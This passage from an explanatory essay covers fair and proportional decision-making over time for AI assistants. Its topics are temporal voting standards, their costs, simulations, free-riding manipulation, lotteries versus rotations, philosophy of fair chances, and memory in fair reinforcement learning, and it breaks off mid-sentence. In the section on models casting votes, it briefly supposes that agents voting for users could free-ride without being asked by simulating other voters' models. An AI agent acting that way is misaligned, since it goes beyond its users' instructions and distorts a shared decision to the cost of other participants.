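Finding a fair sequence can be easier than checking whether a given one is fair. Elkind and colleagues prove that checking whether a sequence satisfies JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Checking is hard because any set of voters might be the neglected group. An auditor could check all 4,095 groups that 12 users can form, but 50 users can form more than 10¹⁵. This difficulty matters if a company publishes its assistant's decisions but didn't make them with a rule that guarantees fairness.

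Some stronger standards are easier to check. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) adapted one, called EJR+, from committee elections. Under EJR+, if no member of a group reaches the satisfaction that the group's agreement justifies, then an option they all approve must win in every round that has one.

These standards start from agreement on a common option, but a group can share interests without agreeing on one. Teh (2026), in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, describes an AI assistant that plans a week of activities. Among the participants who enjoy culture, some prefer concerts and others exhibitions. A good programme could give each of them several activities they like even if no single event suits them all. Full justified representation (FJR) protects such groups, and Teh's new standard, FJR+, implies both FJR and EJR+.

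For each round *r*, let h_r(S) be the largest number of members of *S* who approve the same option. Adding these numbers up gives the most satisfaction that the group could get in total if it made every decision. FJR+ requires at least one member to have β or more satisfying rounds whenever

h₁(S) + h₂(S) + … + h_T(S) > n × β,

where β is a whole number of at least 1. If the two sides are equal, the requirement still applies when *S* contains every voter or when all the non-zero counts are the same.

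Suppose there are ten voters, and a group of six has counts of 4, 3, 3 and 2 over four rounds. The sum is 12, which is more than 10 × 1, so at least one member must be satisfied in at least one round. EJR would guarantee this group nothing, because the most agreement the group can have is three people in three rounds, and 3 × 3 is less than 10.

To check a sequence, an auditor calculates one sum for each value of β, using all the voters with fewer than β satisfying rounds. The auditor doesn't need to check smaller groups separately, because adding members never lowers the counts. For the sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f in the four-voter example, only voters 1 and 2 have fewer than three satisfying rounds. Both approve *a* in all eight rounds, so the sum is 16. The sequence fails because this exceeds 4 × 3 = 12.

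An efficient method can also find a sequence that satisfies FJR+. Ordinary local search for PAV sometimes stops at a sequence that violates FJR. Teh's version subtracts a small multiple of the worst-off voter's satisfaction from the score, so the search can continue past such sequences. It needs all preferences in advance, and the proven upper bound on its running time grows with slightly more than the fifth power of the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds raises the bound more than 100,000-fold. Real cases may take far less time, but the bound gives little assurance for long histories.

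### Rankings instead of approvals

Annotators who help choose a language model's training responses often rank them instead of approving them. A ranking doesn't show whether someone's second choice is nearly as good as the first or unacceptable. Hazon and colleagues therefore treat each person's top *r* responses as approved and ask whether a single sequence can be fair for every value of *r*.

A sequence of responses can't always satisfy EJR at every approval cutoff. Suppose two annotators rank a short, a medium and a long response to each of two prompts. One prefers them in that order and the other in the reverse order. If only first choices count as approved, each annotator can claim one prompt, so they must take turns, with the short response winning once and the long one once. If the top two choices count, both annotators approve the medium response every time. Together they can then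 claim both prompts, and EJR requires at least one of them to approve both winners. Taking turns fails this requirement because the first annotator doesn't approve the long response and the second doesn't approve the short one. The same conflict arises with any larger number of prompts.

Weaker standards are possible to different degrees. The table shows what a rule must know to guarantee them.

| Groups that the standard protects | Same cutoff throughout | Cutoff can vary by round | Cutoff can also vary by person |
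|---|---|---|---|
| Those that agree in some rounds (PJR) | All preferences | Cannot be guaranteed | Cannot be guaranteed |
| Those that agree in every round (weak PJR) | Number of rounds | Number of rounds | Cannot be guaranteed |
| Solid coalitions in every round | Nothing | Nothing | – |

The number of prompts determines whether a compromise is fair. Suppose four annotators have different first choices and the same second choice, *x*. With two prompts, *x* must win at least once. Otherwise two annotators, who make up half the voters and agree on *x*, would get neither their first nor their second choice. With four prompts, each annotator is entitled to one win for their first choice, so *x* must never win. A rule that isn't given the number of prompts in advance can't distinguish these cases.

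A solid coalition is a group whose members all rank the same set of responses above everything else, in whatever order. The four annotators don't form one, because their top two responses differ, so *x* creates no such dilemma. Hazon and colleagues adapt an earlier committee rule to protect solid coalitions that persist in every round, though the set they prefer can change. Each coalition's priority is

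its size / (the number of rounds it has won + 1).

The rule starts with all the responses and narrows them down to the set that the highest-priority coalition prefers. It repeats this with smaller sets until one response is left. If the annotators' first choices always match the groups in the 12-prompt example, the guarantee requires a 6/4/2 split. The rule runs in polynomial time if the cutoff stays the same. If the cutoff can vary, the known version's running time grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

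When each person can have a different cutoff in each round, even weak JR can be impossible. The best worst-case guarantee then comes from letting annotators take turns choosing their favourite answer, a rule that Lackner and Maly consider unacceptable. With *n* annotators and *s* prompts left over after the last complete cycle, a group can fall short of its PJR entitlement by at most ⌊s(n − s)/n⌋ rounds. With 100 annotators and 10,000 prompts, there is no shortfall because everyone gets 100 turns. With 1,000 annotators and 100 prompts, the shortfall can be 90 of the 100 rounds.

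A developer who collects all the rankings before choosing any responses can use offline rules, unlike the operator of a live assistant that answers a group as it goes. But the guarantees apply only to the chosen responses. A model trained on a 6/4/2 mixture might learn to blend the three styles or to use the most common one every time.

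## What does proportional treatment over time cost, and can it be gamed?

A rule that gives minorities their share must sometimes pass over the most popular option, which can lower total satisfaction. In the 12-prompt example, the total fell from 72 to 56.

### The price of proportionality

Teh defines the price of a standard as

the highest total satisfaction of any sequence / the highest total satisfaction of a sequence that meets the standard.

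Total satisfaction counts how many times voters approve a winner. In the 12-prompt example, justified representation (JR) requires only one answer in each style. A 10/1/1 split has a total satisfaction of 66, so the price of JR is 72/66, or about 1.09. The stronger standards PJR and EJR require the 6/4/2 split, at a price of 72/56, or about 1.29.

Teh bounds the highest price that any set of preferences could produce, assuming that every voter approves something in every round and that there are at least as many rounds as voters. The construction behind the main results works with nine voters. Three share a favourite option, and each of the other six wants something that nobody else approves. The table shows the highest possible total satisfaction.

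| Rounds | No requirement | JR | PJR, EJR or EJR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| 90 | 270 | 258 | 150 |

Over nine rounds, each voter can claim one. The six isolated voters' rounds satisfy one person each, and the other three rounds satisfy three people each, for a total of 6 + 9 = 15. Over 90 rounds, JR still requires only one round for each isolated voter, so its price falls from 1.8 to 1.05. The stronger standards give each isolated voter ten rounds, so their price stays at 1.8.

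In general, with *n* voters and *T* rounds, the price of JR is at most

T / (T − n + 2√n − 1).

For 100 voters, this is about 5.3 over 100 rounds and 1.09 over 1,000. For PJR, EJR and EJR+, the worst-case price grows at least in proportion to √n, even when the number of rounds is a large multiple of the number of voters. With 100 voters, the same construction gives a price of about 5.3 over 100 rounds, 1,000 rounds or any other multiple of 100. Teh proves that no price exceeds *n*, so the upper and lower bounds for the stronger standards remain far apart.

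Over the 90 rounds, the three voters who agree go from 90 satisfying rounds each to 30, and the other six go from none to ten each. The total falls because a round that suits an isolated voter suits no one else, so a large drop doesn't mean that any rounds were wasted.

Finding the best sequence that meets a standard is also hard. Teh proves that deciding whether such a sequence can reach a given total is NP-complete, even if preferences never change and no option has more than four supporters. The problem becomes manageable when users fall into a few types whose members always vote alike, as a platform's user segments might.

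### Losses in simulated votes

In the journal version of their paper on Phragmén's rule, Equal Shares and PAV, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) tested how much proportional rules lose in less extreme cases. They placed 20 voters on a square map, in clusters that stood for groups. In each of 50 rounds, 20 new options appeared at random points. Each voter approved the nearest option and any other up to 1.5 times as far away, which came to about two options on average. Chandak and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of four cluster arrangements.

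A voter's utility was the share of rounds whose winner they approved. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average utility and the second is the utility at the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of voters fall below. (Chandak and colleagues didn't use the worst-off voter's utility because it was often zero.)

| Rule | Groups of 2/3 and 1/3 | Groups of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% | Groups of 80% and 20% | Nearby groups of 60% and 40% |
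|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular option | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.03 | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.21 |
| PAV | 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.29 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.27 |
| Equal Shares | 0.40 / 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.60 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.27 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.39 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.61 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.30 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.59 / 0.26 | 0.45 / 0.29 |
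| Taking turns | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.23 |

Popular choice necessarily had the highest average in every arrangement, but in the first two it left the bottom quarter with almost nothing. PAV's average was only 4% to 11% lower, though its loss in the four-group arrangement rose to about 18% with 50 voters and 40 options per round. In Teh's construction with 20 voters and 50 rounds, the loss would be 48%.

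The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same utility. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.54 for popular choice and from 0.14 to 0.22 for all the other rules.

Lack of foresight did little harm in these tests, since Sequential Phragmén's average was within 0.03 of PAV's. But the voters never moved, so past losses were a good guide to who would need help later.

Two of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, are not guaranteed to meet any of the standards. They still did about as well for the bottom quarter as the rules with guarantees, and in the last arrangement they had the lowest Gini coefficients, at 0.14. The guarantees protect groups in unusual cases, and averages over random trials may not show that protection.

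Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to ballots from the 2020 and 2022 general elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. In one county, voters decided an average of 32 issues, including candidate races and yes/no measures. PAV produced a more equal distribution than the method actually used, which elects the most popular option, with almost no loss in average utility. PAV requires all the votes at once, and a single ballot supplies them.

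### Countries that vote through models

In the Moral Machine online experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Chandak and colleagues used the responses to test virtual democracy, in which models learn people's preferences and vote on their behalf. With only 13 comparisons per person, individual models would have been inaccurate, so they trained a model for each of 197 countries. They also trained a combined model on 100 responses from every country.

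The country models then voted in 100 rounds. Each round offered 100 possible outcomes, and each model approved the one it ranked highest. The combined model made its own choice in each round, for comparison.

The combined model and popular choice were almost identical in average utility, 25th percentile and Gini coefficient, and they made the same decision in 84% of rounds. The five rules that aim for proportionality agreed with them less often, had much lower Gini coefficients and left the bottom quarter of countries better off. Equal samples from every country were not enough to make the combined model share its decisions among them, because it applied the same ranking in every round regardless of which countries had lost before.

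Chandak and colleagues got these results on unusually divisive choices, with outcomes drawn from the 500, out of 240,000, on which the countries' rankings differed most. When outcomes were chosen at random, the countries mostly agreed. The test also treated each country as one voter, so it could not detect minorities within countries, and it measured satisfaction by the models' predictions instead of asking people about the decisions.

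### Why averaging favours the majority

Another way to combine people's preferences is to average the models of those preferences, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for the Moral Machine data in 2018. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions.

The model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. A vector of weights represents how much a group cares about each feature of an outcome, and the group prefers whichever outcome has the higher weighted score. The angle between the two groups' vectors measures how much they disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes.

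The averaged vector lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed decisions is

the angle between the averaged vector and the majority's / the angle between the two groups' vectors.

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
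| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority loses most when it disagrees most, which is when a fair share of the disputes would matter most to it.

Exaggeration can make this worse. Suppose the majority cares only about a first feature and the minority only about a second. Honest reports average to weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the majority instead claims weights of 0.90 and −0.43, the second feature cancels out (0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 ≈ 0) and the majority wins every dispute. The minority could respond by changing its own report, and the two groups might never settle. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute under any pair of fixed reports that neither group wants to change.

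The model makes strong assumptions: everyone in a group has the same preferences, differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, and people can report their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problems would remain if preferences varied within groups. The combined model in the Moral Machine test learned from pooled responses instead of averaging the countries' models, so its similarity to popular choice is related to their theorem but doesn't test it.

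### Hiding support for a sure winner

Rules that compensate people for past losses give them a reason to look worse off than they are. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) defines free-riding as dishonestly opposing an option that will win anyway. The voter gets the option they want, but the rule counts the round as a loss and gives them more weight later.

Suppose 12 users in three groups of four share an assistant that uses Sequential Phragmén, which favours supporters with the lowest load from earlier wins. Everyone wants the same answer to the first prompt, but each group wants a different answer to the second. If everyone votes honestly, each user has a load of 1/12 after the first prompt, and the groups tie on the second.

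Now suppose the third group pretends to want a different answer to the first prompt. The shared answer still wins, because its eight remaining supporters would each have a load of only 1/8, compared with 1/4 for the four supporters of the pretended choice. On the second prompt, the third group's answer would give each of its supporters a load of 1/4, while either of the other answers would give each of theirs 3/8. The third group therefore gets the answer it wants on both prompts. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) uses a version with three voters to prove that the rule can be manipulated.

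The gains from hiding support can accumulate. Suppose shared and contested prompts alternate for 12 rounds, and ties between groups go to the group that has won least. Honest voting gives each group two of the six contested answers. If the third group hides its support on every shared prompt, it can win four and leave the others with one each. Its total, including the shared answers, rises from eight to ten, and each of the others falls from eight to seven. Phragmén's rule evens out the groups' loads over time, so the third group, whose load comes only from contested answers, wins more of them than the other two, whose loads also include the shared answers.

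The trick also has risks. The decoy ties with the shared answer on the fifth and eleventh prompts. If the decoy won either tie, the third group would be worse off, with an answer that nobody wanted. If all three groups tried the trick at once, the answer they all wanted would get no votes.

The Method of Equal Shares has the same weakness because voters can save their budgets. In another of Borodin and Lueger's examples, three voters agree in the first three of four rounds, and then none of them can afford the last decision alone. A voter who pretends to disagree in the second and third rounds saves enough to buy the fourth, and is satisfied in all four rounds instead of three.

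Lackner, Maly and Nardi found that free-riding is possible under almost every rule they studied, including the family that contains PAV. But working out whether free-riding would help is computationally hard in general, even for a voter who knows which option will win. Under rules that decide one round at a time, free-riding can also leave the voter less satisfied in later rounds.

### Strategyproofness, now or over time

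A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by voting dishonestly. Choosing the most popular option each time is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help options the voter doesn't want and has no effect on later rounds.

Chandak and colleagues state that no proportional rule for this model can be strategyproof. Other researchers had already proved this for the special case where options and preferences stay the same in every round, and voters in the general model can cast any false vote that works in that case. Borodin and Lueger nevertheless treat the general impossibility as plausible but unproven.

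A weaker property, online strategyproofness, is achievable. It requires only that a voter can't gain in the current round by voting dishonestly in that round. Sequential Phragmén has this property, and so does the Method of Equal Shares if it stops when no group has enough budget left for another decision. The proof uses the fact that under these rules, withdrawing support from a losing option never changes the winner. So if a voter dislikes the current winner, adding a false approval can only replace it with the option they falsely approved, which they don't want either.

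This is enough for people who care mainly about the present decision or can't predict later ones. It doesn't prevent free-riding, because the gain comes after the round in which someone lies. In the example with three groups, it comes one prompt later.

Borodin and Lueger also ask how much one dishonest voter could weaken the guarantees for others. JR still holds, because a voter who gains from lying must have at least one satisfying round, and that is all JR requires for their group. PJR offers less protection. Suppose six of 12 users agree in 120 rounds, so PJR guarantees them 60. If one of the six hides their agreement, PJR guarantees the other five only 50. This loss grows with the number of rounds, although the actual rules may do better than PJR guarantees.

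### Why taking turns becomes proportional

Serial dictatorship, in which users take turns choosing, is fully strategyproof because a user's vote counts only on their own turn, when voting honestly gets them something they approve. But before everyone has had a turn, the rule can fail even weak JR.

Over time, the shortfall becomes small relative to a group's entitlement, because the group can miss out only in the last, incomplete cycle of turns. After *q* complete cycles, a group of *g* users has chosen at least *qg* times, and PJR entitles it to at most (*q* + 1)*g* rounds. The group therefore gets at least *q*/(*q* + 1) of its entitlement, or about 91% after ten cycles and 99% after 100.

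The drawback of turn-taking is low satisfaction in the simulations, where its average utility was 19% to 33% below PAV's. In the version that Chandak and colleagues tested, the user whose turn it was got the first option they approved on a fixed list, whatever others thought of it. Choosing the most popular option that user approves should reduce the loss. The rule would still be strategyproof if people care only whether they approve the winner, because nothing carries over to later rounds.

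### Does the danger remain when models cast the votes?

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes three uses for proportional rules: virtual democracy, mixing the outputs of several generative models, and training preference models on labels from people who disagree.

The trick with the decoy answer requires a vote that depends on what others will do. A fixed model trained on one person's sincere judgements predicts only what that person would approve, so it doesn't withhold support from an option because that option is likely to win. Using such models therefore removes the simplest form of free-riding.

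People could still manipulate the data the models learn from. To free-ride, a group would have to train its model to reject answers that everyone likes. This is cruder than lying in a single round, because the model would also reject such answers when they needed the group's support. Feffer and colleagues show that exaggerated judgements can help a majority when developers average the models.

The danger increases if users can revise their models' instructions between rounds, a possibility that Borodin and Lueger mention as a reason to study online voting. It would increase further if the voters were agents that tried to win as much as possible for their users, since such agents could look for chances to free-ride without being asked. The hardness results offer limited protection because they concern the worst case, and an agent that could query the other voters' models could simulate the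 next few rounds. An operator could make this harder by keeping the models and their votes private.

Errors can have the same effect as lies. If a model underestimates how much its group likes the shared answers, the rule will record too few wins and give the group extra weight. The cutoff for approval also affects how many wins the rule records. In the Moral Machine test, each country approved one outcome out of 100, so a close second choice counted as a loss. If one group's model approved only its favourite and another's approved anything acceptable, the first group would appear to lose more often and would gain influence over later decisions.

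The operator may also be able to manipulate the result by changing the order of decisions, which can affect the outcomes of online rules, as Chandak and colleagues point out. If the three groups' assistant answered the contested prompt first, the third group would have no hidden support to draw on when it voted.

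## Is it enough to give each group a fair chance in every response?

Rules that compensate people for past losses need a record of those losses, which users can exploit. A distributionally pluralistic model works like a lottery, which needs no such record. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives an example from a US survey about increasing education spending. 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority, 34.0% an important but lesser one and 8.2% a lower one, while 3.9% opposed it. A distributionally pluralistic model would give the four answers at those rates.

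In the 12-prompt example, the assistant could pick one of the 12 users at random for each prompt and answer in the style that user prefers. On every prompt, each group would then have a chance of getting its preferred style equal to its share of the users, which is 1/2 for concise, 1/3 for detailed and 1/6 for cautious. As with taking turns, nobody could gain by lying about their preference.

### Twelve draws compared with a rotation

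Klassen and colleagues note that repeated queries to such a model give each group its share in expectation, meaning on average over all possible outcomes of the draws. Cautious users make up a sixth of the total, so their expected number of cautious answers in 12 draws is 2, with a standard deviation of √(12 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 1.29. The chance that they get none is (5/6)¹², about 11%, and the chance that they get fewer than two is 38%. The exact 6/4/2 split comes up only 7% of the time.

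A rotation that repeats three concise answers, two detailed ones and one cautious one gives the cautious users exactly two cautious answers every time. It removes the luck without lowering the expected total satisfaction, which is 56 under either method.

More draws bring the shares closer to their targets, but the typical gap in the number of answers grows:

| Prompts | Expected cautious answers | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of all answers |
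|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 10.8% |
| 120 | 20 | 4.1 | 3.4% |
| 1,200 | 200 | 12.9 | 1.1% |

Random allocation of goods has the same property, with average envy vanishing while total envy grows.

A large number of draws helps only the people who take part in all of them. Suppose 1,000 separate groups with the same make-up each give the assistant 12 prompts. About 2,000 of the 12,000 answers will be cautious, or almost exactly a sixth, and an operator who looks only at the total will see nothing wrong. But in about 110 of the groups, the users who prefer caution will have received no cautious answers. Those users would also find it hard to show that the assistant was biased, since a fair lottery would give them no cautious answers one time in nine.

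The assistant could provide both fair chances and a fair total by shuffling 12 cards, six marked "concise", four "detailed" and two "cautious", and dealing one for each prompt. Before the first deal, every prompt has a one-sixth chance of a cautious answer, and the total is certain to be 6/4/2. However, the assistant has to remember which cards are left, and users who keep count could save an important question until a card they like is due.

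### What is a lost chance worth?

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a fair chance counts for anything once you have lost. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from three axioms. One of them required society's choices to follow the rules of expected utility, under which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Peter Diamond objected to this axiom in 1967. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the objection concerns a good that only one of two people can have. If giving it to either person would be equally valuable, then under the axiom tossing a coin for it has that same value, because the average of two equal values is the same value. Diamond thought this conflicted with people's sense of justice, since the toss gives both people a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer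 that one person gets the good and the other doesn't, with or without the toss.

Broome (1984) argued in *Selecting people randomly* that utilitarianism cannot properly explain when fairness requires random selection. His own theory is based on claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because you owe it to them, not merely because giving it would be beneficial. According to Piller, Broome's theory requires us both to satisfy claims and to satisfy them in proportion to their strength, but only the second requirement is a matter of fairness. Giving nothing to two people with equal claims would therefore be perfectly fair, although usually a waste.

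A lottery is only second-best in fairness, because it gives both claimants an equal chance but only one of them wins. Broome calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the loser's claim. Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five anyway because that does so much more good.

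Broome would weigh fairness in chances against fairness in results, so a large enough gain in the first could justify some loss in the second. In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) argues that fairness in results always comes first, and that chances, and so lotteries, matter only between options whose results are equally fair. David Wasserman goes further, holding that a lottery can express people's equal status but doesn't make the allocation any fairer.

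These views conflict over a single kidney, but much less over 12 prompts. The rotation guarantees the cautious users two answers, while 12 separate draws would give them two only on average. If results matter most, the rotation is clearly better. Broome's theory also seems to favour it, because the theory treats a lottery as a substitute for proportional satisfaction, which the rotation provides directly. The shuffled cards would satisfy both philosophers, since they guarantee the same share and also give everyone a fair chance in each position.

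The dispute matters more for what the assistant owes to users who have already lost. If a chance is a kind of satisfaction, cautious users who got nothing from 12 fair draws have still received something. Lazenby uses this idea against Wasserman. When chances come one after another, it seems right to give the next one to somebody who hasn't had one, and a purely expressive view can't explain why a past chance should count if it produced nothing. But if only results count, the cautious users are two answers short and should get priority. The view that only results count seems more plausible for an assistant, because people come to it for usable answers.

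Even equal chances can require a memory. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case devised by Gerard Vong in which sailors A and B fall overboard and the ship has one buoy. B wins a draw for it, but C and D fall in before anyone throws it. There are three ways to run a second draw:

| Second draw | A's overall chance | B's | C's | D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
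| B, C and D, with equal chances | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four, with equal chances | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B has 1/2, C and D have 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The overall chances are the ones A and B had before the first draw. The first method, which Vong attributes to Broome, favours the sailors who fell in later. Vong prefers the second, but it ignores B's win, so B could win several draws and still drown after losing the last one. Le Blevennec therefore supports the third, which Broome suggested in reply to Vong. An assistant that answers a new prompt each time mostly avoids this problem, but one that allocates a single place to a changing queue of applicants would not.

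### Preventing the same people from losing everywhere

Lotteries are most useful when several decision-makers cannot share a record. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, point out that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring tools. If those tools rank applicants the same way, the companies may all reject the same people. The share of people who get nothing from any decision-maker is called the systemic exclusion rate.

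Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to four employers, each of which has 25 interviews to offer. If all four use the same ranking, they interview the same 25 people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If each holds its own lottery, about 32% (0.75⁴) get no interview. A rotation could give everyone an interview, because there are 100 interviews for 100 people, but the employers would have to tell one another whom they had interviewed.

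When claims differ in strength, Jain and colleagues follow Broome and propose a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better chances and every genuine claim has some chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighting can still be very unfair. In a version of his objection that Jain and colleagues consider, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a donated kidney, another has a 1% chance, and the second patient wins the kidney. They respond by proposing a partial lottery, which gives, say, half of the places to the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among the people nearest the cutoff.

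In their simulations, this partial lottery reduced the expected share of successful selections by less than 0.05. In one setting, where a quarter of applicants were selected and there were more than two decision-makers, it reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20%, with a loss of 2%.

The loss may be smaller still when the scores are uncertain. Jain and colleagues used Swiss data from 2003 to simulate giving job-search help to the people most likely to remain unemployed for a year. Picking the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right only 63.3% of the time, averaged over three types of model. They also trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got help directly, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had put them there. With one type of model, assigning 32% of the places by lottery lowered accuracy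 only from 64.3% to 64.1%. A ranking that looks decisive may therefore depend on differences too small for the data to support.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot that names universities. If many such services use one underlying model and always name its top choice, they could all leave out a university that is almost as suitable. Drawing lots among the suitable universities would prevent this even if the services never exchanged data.

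### When is a lottery the wrong tool?

Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court must decide whether the accusations against each defendant are true, rather than weigh competing claims to a scarce good. An assistant answering a factual question must similarly decide what is true. If 10% of a population believe something false, a model that answered in the same proportions as the population would repeat the falsehood 10% of the time, and those proportions would not help the users who received the false answer.

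Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively or nearly everyone accepts it, and reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive or many people support it. A lottery makes sense only among reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. Whoever sets that window decides which groups can enter the lottery.

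Random variation is also a problem where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour. If an answer about drug doses has a 1% chance of being dangerous, 1,000 conversations will produce about ten dangerous answers. The safe answers that other people received do not make up for the harm those ten cause.

A lottery over people's favourite answers can also miss a good compromise. When the two annotators rank short, medium and long responses in opposite orders, drawing one annotator's first choice gives each of them their favourite half the time and their least favourite the other half. It never selects the medium response, which both might accept every time. On questions of opinion, the compromise can be an Overton-style answer that sets out several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write such answers,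 whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several community-specific models. This works for long answers but not for actions such as booking dinner, where the assistant has to choose one restaurant.

### How closely do models match a population?

A lottery is fair only if its odds are right. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of open-weight models on 59 economics questions from a US survey. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, further trained to act as an assistant. The paper measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the population's.

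| Task | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as individual respondents | 0.25–0.27 | 0.37–0.46 |
| Estimate the percentages directly | 0.22–0.28 | 0.19–0.29 |

When the post-trained models answered as respondents, their error was higher than the 0.27 that comes from treating all the options as equally likely. Always giving the most popular answer to the question about education spending would produce an error of 0.46. The post-trained models' responses were far more alike than the base models', even with the sampling temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups about twofold.

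Post-trained models were generally better at estimating the percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6, a larger commercial model, had an error of only 0.14 on this task. A developer who wants a fair lottery might therefore do better to have a model estimate the odds and ordinary software make the draw. It is unclear whether the largest models are equally poor at answering in the role of respondents, because their developers don't release the base versions needed for comparison.

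Training on survey results can bring the probabilities of a model's answers closer to the spread of opinion in a population. Jo trained a small Llama model this way, which reduced its average distance from US opinion on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that also counts how far apart the options are. Open-ended questions were harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, the total variation distance fell by only 7 percentage points, to 0.67, and the model trained on them lost some of its creative ability. Survey data is also unavailable for many populations and topics. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) instead estimates the opinions of demographic groups and combines them, using public demographic data but no opinion data. In most of its comparisons, this came closer to the real distributions than methods trained on opinion data.

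## How much of the past should count?

A rule that guarantees a fair total requires a record of past decisions, because the current situation often doesn't show who was served earlier. A lottery can work without this record. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a welfare function ranks people from worst off to best off, which action is best in the same situation can change depending on what everyone has accumulated. Adding the accumulated totals to the description of the situation solves this problem, but the totals can grow without limit.

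### When is a finite memory enough?

Alamdari and colleagues prove exactly when a system needs only a finite memory. Their memory has a fixed number of states and a rule that picks the next state from the current one, the latest action and the resulting situation. The memory and the current situation should together determine everyone's status, meaning how well each party has fared so far.

A finite memory is enough to compute the status if and only if the status function is "value-regular". This means that the function has finitely many possible values and that, for each value, a machine with a fixed number of states can read the history one step at a time and determine whether it produces that value. The memory can run all these machines side by side, and exactly one will accept the history. Conversely, any finite memory that computes the status is itself a machine of this kind.

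A status that shows who got the last doughnut is value-regular, since the memory needs only one state per person, but a running total isn't, because it can take infinitely many values.

Even a status with only two values can be impossible to track with a limited memory. Suppose the status is 1 if A and B have had equally many doughnuts and 0 otherwise, and the memory has 100 states. If A starts by getting anywhere from 0 to 100 doughnuts in a row, there are 101 possible histories, so at least two of them must leave the memory in the same state. Say these are the histories with 20 and 50 doughnuts. If B then gets 20, the totals are equal in the first history but not in the second. The memory is still in the same state in both, so it can't give the correct status for both.

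The limit matters less over a short horizon. With 24 doughnuts and three children, there are only 2,925 possible combinations of totals. The theorem also concerns working out people's status, which can take more memory than treating them fairly. If all three children are always present, a server can serve them in rotation and remember only whose turn it is.

### Learning from imagined records

A bigger memory makes learning slower, because the system has to learn what to do for every combination of situation and record. Alamdari and colleagues address this with FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories). Q-learning is a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action and revises the estimate after every step.

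FairQCM learns from several cases at each step. Suppose three customers have had 4, 2 and 2 doughnuts, and the server gives the next one to the second customer, making the totals 4, 3 and 2. The learner updates its estimates from that step. It then works out what the same step would have done with other totals, such as changing 5, 3 and 3 to 5, 4 and 3, and learns from those cases too. It needs no further trials to do this because it knows how the totals change and how the reward depends on them.

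The learner has to choose the imagined records before it sees the outcome. If it imagined alternatives only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. If it chooses them beforehand and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates hold, the lookup-table version converges to the best policy. The method also assumes that the record itself doesn't affect what happens next. If neglected customers stopped coming, the imagined steps would mislead the learner unless the description of the situation included their discouragement.

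In the first experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut allocated to an absent customer goes to waste. The score is based on Nash welfare, the product of everyone's totals. Alamdari and colleagues compared FairQCM with four other learners:

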